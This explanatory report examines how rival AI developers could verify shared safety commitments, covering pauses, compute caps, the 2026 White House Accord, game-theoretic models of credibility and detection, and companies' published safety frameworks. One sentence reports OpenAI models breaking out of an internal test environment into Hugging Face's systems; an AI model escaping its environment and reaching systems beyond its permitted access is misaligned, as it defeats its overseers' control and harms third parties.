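# How rival AI developers could verify each other's safety commitments

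## What do rival AI developers promise each other, and what would it mean to verify a promise?

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. During 2026 several of their leaders said that development needed to slow down, but most of their proposals depended on rivals slowing down together, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported. The clearest statement of that condition is in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026. The company wrote that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic did not promise to do so, and even this expectation depended on verification systems that did not yet exist.

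Anthropic wrote the post out of concern about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors without human help. It thought the world should have the option to pause if that came close, but that a pause would be harder to verify than an arms treaty. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, its inputs have many other uses, and a company that secretly continued while the others stopped could take the lead. As a precedent, Anthropic pointed to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a class of missiles and inspected each other's sites. But such regimes took decades to build, and Anthropic does not think AI developers have that long.

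### From training run to release

A large language model is a program with a vast set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training run fits those numbers to data. In the first and broadest stage, pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, and the training program adjusts the parameters after each prediction to make the next one slightly better. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes this as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. Later training refines the model. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the developer shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. Throughout training, staff test what the model can do and how it behaves.

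After that the developer can run the finished model to produce answers or actions, which is called inference. The company's own staff have usually been using the model before its public release, and this internal deployment has become a large part of what a frontier model is for. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026.

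All of these stages need compute, the processing work that chips do. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. If 100,000 chips each perform 10^15 operations a second for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the total is 10^5 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A real run would get less out of the same hardware because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The same chips can run models for customers one week and train a new model the next.

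A promise can apply at any of these points. Developers could agree not to start a run, to stop one part-way, to finish certain tests before staff use the model, or to hold back its release. Outsiders can normally see only the release, and a model can do harm well before that. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). One was a research prototype that OpenAI said it had never meant to release, so a promise covering only public release would not have applied to it.

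Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has reached a similar conclusion about where rules should apply. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) sets out principles for American legislation and, separately, the steps Anthropic is taking on its own. He wants the law to require a risk assessment when a company starts training a new frontier model, when it starts using the model internally, and at general release.

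### Promises to act, to refrain and to stay under a limit

The oldest promises in this field commit developers to doing something. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers to test the safety and security of their systems before public release, according to the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). A company that keeps such a promise has test results it can show as evidence, though an outsider may still doubt whether the tests were any good.

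A negative commitment, a promise not to do something, leaves no such product. Anthropic is testing one on itself. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), for 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model in research meant to improve the next generation. Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. The trial shows how hard a negative commitment can be to check. During the 14 days, Anthropic may still use the model for security and safety research once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. The same staff could therefore run the same model on the same chips for either permitted or forbidden research, so a record that the model ran on day five would not show whether they had broken the rule.

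Developers can also promise to stay under a limit, which could be an amount of compute, say 10^26 FLOP for any one run, or a level of measured ability. OpenAI has suggested limits on ability, with thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Limits are easier to accept than a ban because they allow work to continue. According to ABC News, Amodei compared them to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles and left each side its deterrent. The parties also need to agree on how to count. Under a compute cap, they have to settle whether training after pre-training counts towards the total, and whether two half-sized runs whose results the developer combines are one run or two. A rival also has to trust that the reported total leaves nothing out, so a limit raises the same difficulty as the negative commitment, because the company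 must show that it made no runs beyond the ones it declared.

### Detection, verification and enforcement

Detection means noticing signs that a company may have broken a promise. Verification is harder, because it requires evidence strong enough to convince a distrustful party that the company is keeping its promise. Enforcement is what happens to a company that breaks its promise, from a fine to rivals dropping their own restraint.

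Suppose two developers adopted the 14-day rule, and one then released a strong new model much sooner than anyone expected. The other would have detected a sign of possible cheating, but it would not know that its rival had cheated, since the early release could also have come from extra chips or a good idea. A sign of cheating that appears when the firm has complied is a false alarm, and suspicious competitors could easily act on one. To verify the promise, someone would have to go through the records of which model did which research, judge the purpose of each job, and check that the records were complete. Detection and verification would not punish a violation, so the companies would also need a term that did, perhaps by releasing the injured party from its own wait.

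All of this assumes that both sides agree on what was promised. Anthropic wrote in June that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Its own conduct since then illustrates why. In November the company delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, but continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei acknowledged will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News. That isn't improper, since Anthropic chose the delay for itself. But if a competitor had promised the same delay in return, the two would have needed to define "smaller-scale" with a number. Without one, no inspector could tell whether either had kept its word.

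The example also separates a promise to the public from a promise that rivals rely on. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had quietly trained the model anyway, it would have misled its customers and the public, and a newspaper could have exposed it a year later with some effect. By then, a rival that had held back its own model in exchange would have lost six weeks it could not recover. A shared commitment, in which two or more developers promise on the same terms and each relies on the others, therefore needs stronger evidence than a public pledge does, and needs it sooner.

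Companies that make identical promises do not necessarily rely on each other to keep them. In late 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office, FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* asked 16 companies that had signed the 2023 pledges whether they would stick to them. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. FedScoop also found it unclear whether the companies had done the promised work because of the pledge or would have done it anyway. They had made the same promises to a government, and it seems unlikely that any of them had planned its own work around the others' compliance.

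### The White House Accord

The most prominent shared terms today are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.) President Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with six executives. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Lisa Su of AMD, another chip maker, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

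The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as the developer intends) during training and deployment. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
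4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports from everyone below it and sees to it that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The agreement is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that the agreement creates no legal duty and no penalties, and that no federal agency supervises compliance. It doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, how independent the auditor has to be or what methods to use, and the companies need not publish the audit results.

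Some of this became more definite on 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies to discuss implementation. According to the White House statement, as reported by CNA (2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance with the Accord, which is looser wording than the White House used for the other milestones.

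Rivals can check at least part of the Accord because it sets dates. In early January they can ask whether each company has an auditor under contract, and a company that has one loses little by saying so. It is harder for them to check what the auditor finds, because the reports go to the company's own board. The terms are also all promises to act rather than to refrain. A developer could train the largest model it can afford, give it to staff on the day training ends and release it soon afterwards, and still comply if its controls worked and its auditor and committee were in place. No reported term makes one company's duty depend on another's behaviour. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reprints text in which the signatories commit themselves to the controls whether or not anyone requires them. That is to their credit,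 but it makes the Accord closer to six parallel pledges than to a bargain.

### What exists in December 2026 and what is only a proposal

No publicly known agreement between frontier developers forbids or caps training, internal use or release. There is the Accord, and companies have made various promises individually. In September Anthropic committed to taking in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access much like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. The two promises match, but no contract connects them. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a Saturday in September when the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. They agreed on a direction but set no terms. Anthropic's delay and its 14-day trial bind only Anthropic, which can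 end either when it likes.

The rest are proposals, including Amodei's hope that the leading laboratories will agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, his waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and OpenAI's capability thresholds. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing development, which they said the world lacks. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction risk from AI, have gone further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in capability but let people keep using today's safe applications. No government has adopted it.

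Anthropic's conditional offer of June falls somewhere between these groups, and it is unclear how much of it still stands. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that he still thinks stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland (2026) quotes this passage in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees with it, and wants a pause as soon as possible. Amodei's statement is compatible with the June offer, which applied only if verification systems existed and could be met by a slowdown as well as a pause. But a competitor deciding whether to rely on the offer would probably now read it as an offer to slow down. Amodei does not expect voluntary measures to be enough and wants the rules in law.

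OpenAI described its side of the problem the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a real competitive cost, and it wrote that it increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories are working to comparable standards.

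## Why is a rival's word not enough?

OpenAI could have asked the other laboratories what standards they worked to, and they would probably have answered, but it is hard to know how much such an answer is worth. Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that take no money or effort to make, bind no one and cannot be checked. In *Cheap Talk*, a survey of the theory, Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue that such statements can be worth something but do not always lead to a good outcome, depending on whether the speaker would gain from misleading the listener.

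A simple example is a job applicant who knows whether her ability is high or low. If she would be happiest in the job that suits her ability, she will tell the employer the truth, and the employer can believe her even though saying so takes no effort. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claim that her ability is high.

AI developers are probably somewhere between these cases. They all want to avoid a disaster, but each would also like its rivals to hold back a little more than it does itself. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models communication between parties whose interests overlap only partly. In the model, the informed party reports only a range that contains the truth, and its reports can be more informative the closer the two parties' interests are.

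In a small version of their model, a developer has slowed its work by some fraction between 0 and 1, and its rival considers every fraction equally likely. The rival will slow by as much as it thinks the developer has, and the developer would like it to slow by 0.1 more than that. An exact figure is not credible, because the rival would expect the developer to add 0.1 to it. But the developer can credibly say either "a little", meaning less than 0.3, or "a lot", meaning more. The rival responds with the average of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. A developer that has slowed by exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so developers that have slowed less prefer to say "a little" and those that have slowed more prefer to say "a lot". If the developer wanted its rival to slow by 0.25 more, even these two messages would not be credible, and the rival would learn nothing. Competitors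 may not be able to convey much more through talk than vague support for a slower pace, like the statements the four biggest laboratories made in September.

### Promises about what a firm will do

A promise is harder to believe than a report, because the speaker can still change what it does. Farrell and Rabin put two questions to any promise. If the listener believes it, does the speaker then have a reason to keep it? If so, the promise is self-committing. And does the speaker want the listener to believe it only when it is true? If so, it is self-signaling. They apply both tests to two well-known games, with these payoffs for one player:

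| | Both cooperate | Only the other player cooperates | Neither cooperates | Only this player cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 7 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Stag hunt | 9 | 8 | 7 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, so a promise to cooperate fails both tests. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or rabbits separately, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. A promise to hunt the stag is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to cooperate wants to do the same.

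A rival's promise to cooperate doesn't show that it will, even when cooperation would benefit both sides. In a stag hunt, two players do best by hunting the stag together. But Aumann (1990), in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, pointed out that even a player who has decided to hunt rabbits is better off if the other goes after the stag (a payoff of 8 instead of 7). Each player will therefore urge cooperation whatever it intends to do, so in Aumann's view an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do". Similarly, a developer that calls for a pause would gain from its rivals' pausing whether or not it meant to pause itself.

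Farrell and Rabin accepted the logic but suspected that talk would help anyway, and there is some evidence for that. Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, had students in Barcelona play stag hunts for money with anonymous partners who changed every round. Without messages, they cooperated 35 percent of the time. When one player could first send a non-binding written promise to cooperate, the receiver cooperated 94 percent of the time, and the senders kept their word just as often. The notes did not help in a prisoner's dilemma, where senders promised to cooperate 80 percent of the time but 90 percent of all choices were to defect.

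Charness also reversed the order, so that senders had to commit to their own move before writing the note, and the receivers knew it. Cooperation after a promise then fell to about half, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from those without messages. The players were students playing for about ten dollars, and in an earlier experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton, which Charness cites, messages helped much less even in the usual order. But the effect of the order seems relevant to AI, because a company that calls for restraint after buying the chips for its next training run is in much the same position as a sender who has already moved.

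### Which game are the developers playing?

Talk between developers could therefore help somewhat in a stag hunt but almost not at all in a prisoner's dilemma. Journalists and people in the industry usually describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) does so in its headline, and the laboratory employees who petitioned for pacing in July wrote that no company could slow down alone. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) formalizes this view by defining each side's payoff as its own capability minus some multiple of its opponent's. A side that pauses alone loses ground immediately, while the danger from unsafe AI lies in the future, so both cut safety work to the minimum. However, the payoff leaves out accidents, and that omission largely determines the result.

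Katzke and Futerman (2025) disagree in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that a race between states towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, makes war and loss of control so likely that each state should prefer mutual restraint. They see this as a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which neither side wants to cheat if it expects the other to comply. Verification then only has to make each side confident enough that the other will comply, and they think it could be far from perfect.

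Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, gave a general rule for when to cooperate in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Cooperating is rational if its expected payoff is higher than that of defecting, given the probability p that the rival cooperates. With the stag hunt payoffs above, this means 9p > 8p + 7(1 − p), so p has to exceed 7/8. Even in a stag hunt, a firm would need to be almost 90 percent sure that its rival will cooperate. If a firm that cooperated alone got 5 instead of 0, the threshold would drop to two thirds. Askell and colleagues therefore count limited losses when a partner cheats among the conditions that favor cooperation, along with trust, large gains from a deal that holds, small gains from cheating and heavy losses if everyone defects.

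Developers may also be in neither game. In the race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player earns 2 per round if both develop unsafely and only 1 if both develop safely. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe expect 68, multiplied by the chance that the accumulated risk does not wipe out their winnings. So they are better off being safe only if the risk of losing everything is above about 13 percent. Companies that think the danger is below their own break-even point would not want an agreement, however well they could verify it. People who disagree about which game developers are in are therefore largely disagreeing about how dangerous the technology is.

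Anthropic's June warning about companies that secretly continue during a pause suggests that developers face a prisoner's dilemma rather than a stag hunt. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) quotes the company calling the incentive to defect quietly "enormous". In a stag hunt, a company that expected the others to pause would have no such incentive. It seems safer to plan for the prisoner's dilemma and ask what could hold a deal together even then.

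### How likely does detection have to be?

Repetition can sustain cooperation. Askell and colleagues note that a prisoner's dilemma that the same players face repeatedly comes to resemble a stag hunt, because a player who cheats now risks losing the others' cooperation later. A short calculation gives the chance of detection needed to sustain cooperation this way.

Suppose time is divided into periods, such as quarters. A developer's benefit is c in each period in which everyone complies, d in a period in which it cheats secretly, and n in each period after the deal has collapsed and everyone is racing again. It benefits most when it cheats secretly and least when everyone is racing, so d > c > n. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the developer gives to the next period compared with this one. Let q be the chance per period that the others catch a cheater, in which case they abandon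 the deal for good.

1. A developer that cheats for one period gains d − c.
2. If the others catch it, it loses c − n in every later period. The weights on those periods are δ, δ², δ³ and so on, which add up to δ/(1 − δ), so the total loss is worth δ(c − n)/(1 − δ) today.
3. The loss occurs with probability q, so complying pays if d − c ≤ q × δ(c − n)/(1 − δ).

Rearranged, the condition is

q ≥ (1 − δ)(d − c) / (δ(c − n)).

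The same condition also applies to a developer that plans to keep cheating until someone notices. If cheating for one period brings no net gain, cheating for several periods doesn't either.

Take c = 3 and n = 1, in whatever units a company measures its success.

| Situation | δ | d | Lowest catch rate per period that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient industry | 0.9 | 5 | 11% |
| Race near its end | 0.6 | 5 | 67% |
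| Larger prize for cheating | 0.9 | 12 | 50% |
| Decisive lead | 0.9 | above 21 | none |

The 11 percent chance of detection each period is surprisingly low. At that rate a cheater would go nine periods on average before anyone noticed, yet cheating still isn't worthwhile, because the cheater gains 2 and risks losing a future worth 18. δ reflects both a company's patience and the chance that there will be a next period, so even a perfectly patient company would have a δ of 0.9 if it saw a 10 percent chance each period that the contest would end.

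At δ = 0.6, a company expects the contest to last two and a half periods on average. The future at stake is then worth only 3, so the others have to catch two cheaters in three to deter cheating. Below δ = 0.5, even certain detection is not enough. Askell and colleagues make the same point when they write that very fast progress would make AI development more like a game played once. This is a problem for the proposals of 2026, because companies that believe they are nearer to AI that builds its own successors may want a deal more, but the loss of future cooperation deters them less.

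A decisive lead can make cheating worth more than all future cooperation. This happens if d is above 21, because a single period of cheating then brings in more than 18. The cheater comes out ahead even if it is caught, so the threat of losing future cooperation cannot deter it. The parties would have to stop the violation midway, reduce the gain from cheating or add a further penalty.

### Why late discovery deters less

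In the formula, the others react in the next period. But a secret training run might be discovered only much later, when someone leaks it or the resulting model appears. If a single violation is discovered after L periods, δ^L replaces δ in the denominator of the condition. With δ = 0.9 and d = 5, the required chance of discovery rises from 11 percent to 19 percent for a delay of six periods and 35 percent for twelve. At 22 periods, even certain discovery is not enough. With δ = 0.6, a delay of two periods is already too long.

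When companies check each other more often, each check can be less likely to catch a cheater and still deter cheating. Two companies that check once a year, and value next year's payoffs at 60 percent of this year's, need a 67 percent chance of catching a cheater at each check. If they check monthly, the same impatience means they value next month's payoffs at about 96 percent of this month's, and a chance of just over 4 percent per check is enough. Over a year, that gives them about a 41 percent chance of catching a cheater.

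How soon cheating must be discovered also depends on how fast the cheater can turn its secret work into a lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, in which the follower may secretly keep working. Discovery helps the leader only if it comes while the leader can still restart and stay ahead. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, the follower gets 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from cheating undetected and 1.0 from cheating and being discovered in time, so a 32 percent chance of timely discovery is enough to deter it.

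At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep adding chips, which would speed up a secret program, so catching up takes 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two. By then the inspectors have less than half the original time to get the same 32 percent, so they must monitor about twice as intensively. On Gan's assumptions about cost, monitoring becomes more expensive than the agreement is worth to the parties after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months.

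Gan chose these values for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The mechanism should apply to companies too, probably with less time to spare. In the model, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and Amodei has said the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### What costly signals add

A developer can make its word more credible by backing it with a costly act. In the signaling theory that Farrell and Rabin contrast with cheap talk, such an act is informative if it is worth the cost only to someone telling the truth. Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* builds on work that adds costly signals to Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk, including payments that benefit nobody.

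With the numbers above, suppose the chance of catching a cheater is 50 percent per period. A patient developer (δ = 0.9) will comply, and the deal is worth 20 more to it than racing. A developer that expects the race to end soon (δ = 0.6) will sign and cheat until the others find out, which is worth about 5.7 more to it than racing. If joining means giving up 10, only the patient developer will join. But if the others could never catch a cheater, the patient developer would cheat too, so this kind of signal cannot replace detection.

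A developer can give up something valuable by publishing the trade secret behind its lead. This also lowers d, because a secret run would no longer use anything its rivals lack. But publication speeds up everyone, including companies that never joined the deal.

A deposit increases the punishment for cheating instead. In the race near its end, where the others had to catch 67 percent of cheaters, a deposit of 5 that a cheater forfeits one period later cuts the required rate to 33 percent. With δ = 0.9 and d = 30, where the formula gave no answer, a deposit of 40 brings the required rate to 50 percent. A deposit also answers Aumann's objection, because Farrell and Rabin observe that an invitation to cooperate becomes self-signaling if a cheater ends up sufficiently worse off than if there had never been a deal. The companies would need someone they all trust to hold the money and decide who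 had broken the promise.

A developer could also take a step that is hard to reverse, such as leasing its spare chips to outside customers for as long as the agreement lasts. This would limit what it could do in secret, so it would reduce the temptation to cheat as well as show good faith. Companies' measures so far are weaker. Anthropic can end its 14-day trial at any time, and rivals who could not see OpenAI's computers had only its word for what it gave up in the September pause.

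Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. If opening its records to outsiders makes a developer's claims verifiable in this sense, its rivals can also draw conclusions from what it leaves out.

### Where the formula could mislead

The formula treats the companies as equals, but in practice each has its own threshold, and a deal holds only if even the most tempted company has enough reason to comply. A company in third place may gain little from a deal that freezes the ranking. If complying is worth 2 to it instead of 3, the required catch rate at δ = 0.9 rises from 11 percent to 33 percent. According to Askell and colleagues, close competition makes cheating more tempting, because a small cheat may be enough to take the lead.

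Nobody knows d, either. A secret run might produce nothing or a breakthrough, and each company can judge its own prospects better than its rivals can. At δ = 0.9, each extra point of d raises the required catch rate by 5.6 percentage points, so a system designed for d = 5 would be far too weak if d were actually 12. The parties would have to plan for the largest gain they think plausible.

The threat to abandon the deal is probably the weakest part. After one company catches the other cheating, both would still earn more by returning to the deal than by racing forever, and both know this in advance. If the collapse lasts only one period, the cheater risks losing at most 1.8 to gain 2, so no catch rate deters it. Deterrence requires a catch rate of 58 percent if the collapse lasts two periods and 41 percent if it lasts three.

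A company that believes racing is dangerous has a further reason not to carry out its threat to restart. In Gan's model, restarting after discovering cheating recovers 1.2 in strategic position and loses 0.8 in money and extra risk, so the threat is credible. The 0.8 assumes that the country values survival for its own sake at 1. If that value were above 3, restarting would no longer be worthwhile, and a cheater could ignore the threat. Rivals may therefore find it easiest to dismiss threats from the parties that care most about safety.

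The formula also leaves out false accusations against honest companies, which economists include when they model cartels with noisy information. And it applies only to rivals that weigh the gains and risks of cheating. At the 32 percent that deters Gan's follower, a follower that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Monitoring would have to be about six times as intensive to cut that chance to 10 percent.

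## What do developers' published reports show about the promises already made?

Most of what rivals know about each other's safety work comes from documents the developers write about themselves. A safety framework is a company's policy on severe risks. It names the abilities the company would consider dangerous in a model, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards such a model would need. A system card accompanies a new model and contains the company's test results. In February 2026 Anthropic added the risk report, which covers all its public models and its riskiest internal ones and explains why the company thinks the remaining risk is acceptable.

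A rival can learn from a framework what a company intended when it wrote the document, but not whether the company acted on it. It can repeat some of the tests in a system card once the model is public, but cannot see the tests the company left out. Published reports fall short of verifiable disclosure because outsiders cannot confirm most of what is in them.

Published reports are still more credible than claims a company could falsify without risk. A detailed false statement is risky when many people know the truth, and under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) at least 200 employees receive each complete risk report. Rivals can also put some trust in embarrassing admissions, since a company seems to have little reason to invent them. In October 2024 Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of its own policy. In one case it had finished a round of tests three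 days after a three-month deadline, and in another it had skipped some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. But rivals saw only the lapses that Anthropic had noticed and chosen to publish, and in the same update it extended the deadline to six months.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Its policy requires outside review only if the trust that oversees the company asks for it, or if a model could automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the public report omits information that a safety researcher would need. The reviewers can criticise Anthropic in public but cannot reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. A rival checking a compute cap would most want to know the cost and size.

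The reports may also come too late. When Anthropic decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Under a rule like its 14-day trial, the waiting period could end before rivals read anything about the model.

### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how much public documents can show about compliance by scoring all 16 companies that had signed the eight commitments of 2023. Because the commitments were loosely worded, the researchers first broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each copied word for word from the text. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy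 and protects children.

For each company and indicator, the researchers searched documents the company had released by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. A company got one point if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations and agreed on 363 (76 percent). The whole team discussed the rest. They blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording in the commitments, so two developers reading the same promise would probably disagree about as often.

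The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73), and Apple came last with 13. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but its company scores match the lower number.) The strongest area was watermarking, at 92 percent, though companies that make no images or audio got those points automatically.

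A company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept it. Only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public, so a company could keep the other seven without publishing anything. Publishing details of how it protects its model weights might even help someone steal them. A company could also score points without complying, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even if the company's other conduct conflicted with the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

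Silence is weaker evidence of a broken promise when companies that keep the promise often stay silent too. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company has kept a promise. If 60 percent of companies that keep it publish evidence, and 30 percent of those that break it publish equally convincing evidence, then silence lowers the chance to 36 percent. But with weight security, perhaps 90 percent of compliant companies would publish nothing, as would all the noncompliant ones. Silence would then lower the chance only to 47 percent, so the 11 zeros are very weak evidence about who protects their weights.

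Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and that companies report what they did, for instance six months after signing. A company's silence would then be stronger evidence that it had not kept its promise, because a company that had would no longer have a good excuse for not reporting.

Other studies grade the quality of companies' safety policies, not whether companies keep them. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to early June. Anthropic got the top grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. A company that promised almost nothing could fail even if it kept its promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is more relevant to verification because it finds many of the commitments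 in the twelve frameworks it covers too vague for outsiders to tell whether the company has kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice now in use at its peers would score only 54 percent, three times the median.

### The frameworks promised in Seoul

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework, and four more joined later. This promise is much easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published one. The latest full count is in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR found that 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework by December 2025, including all the leading American developers.

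METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published no such framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. More signatories may have published frameworks since, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found none from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and was urging Mistral to publish a full one.

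The signatories had also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. The frameworks from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had no conditions for halting development. By that measure, only eight of the 20 signatories had put the promise to stop development into a published policy.

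Even that number is probably out of date. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and some cite their competitors' actions as a reason.

### Promises that change after a company makes them

Changes to Anthropic's policy are the easiest to follow because the company publishes every version and a list of changes. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Companies that keep poorer records may have changed theirs just as much without anyone noticing.

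Anthropic's policy used to define AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards for models of a certain ability. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the promised definition was missing. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. The company later added that it had defined which abilities would call for ASL-4, but the original promise had also included tests to give warning of those abilities.

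Anthropic had dropped the promise on 31 March 2025, weeks before the release. It explained in its changelog that dangerous abilities do not fall naturally into separate levels, so defining each level in advance would add needless complexity. Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The argument is reasonable, but the summary on Anthropic's version-history page includes only the new commitment, not the one it replaced. A competitor relying on that summary would have thought the old promise still stood.

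The larger change came in February 2026. Until then Anthropic had described its policy, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that pledge. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- One company's restraint does little if others go ahead. Developers with the weakest safeguards would then set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do leading safety research.
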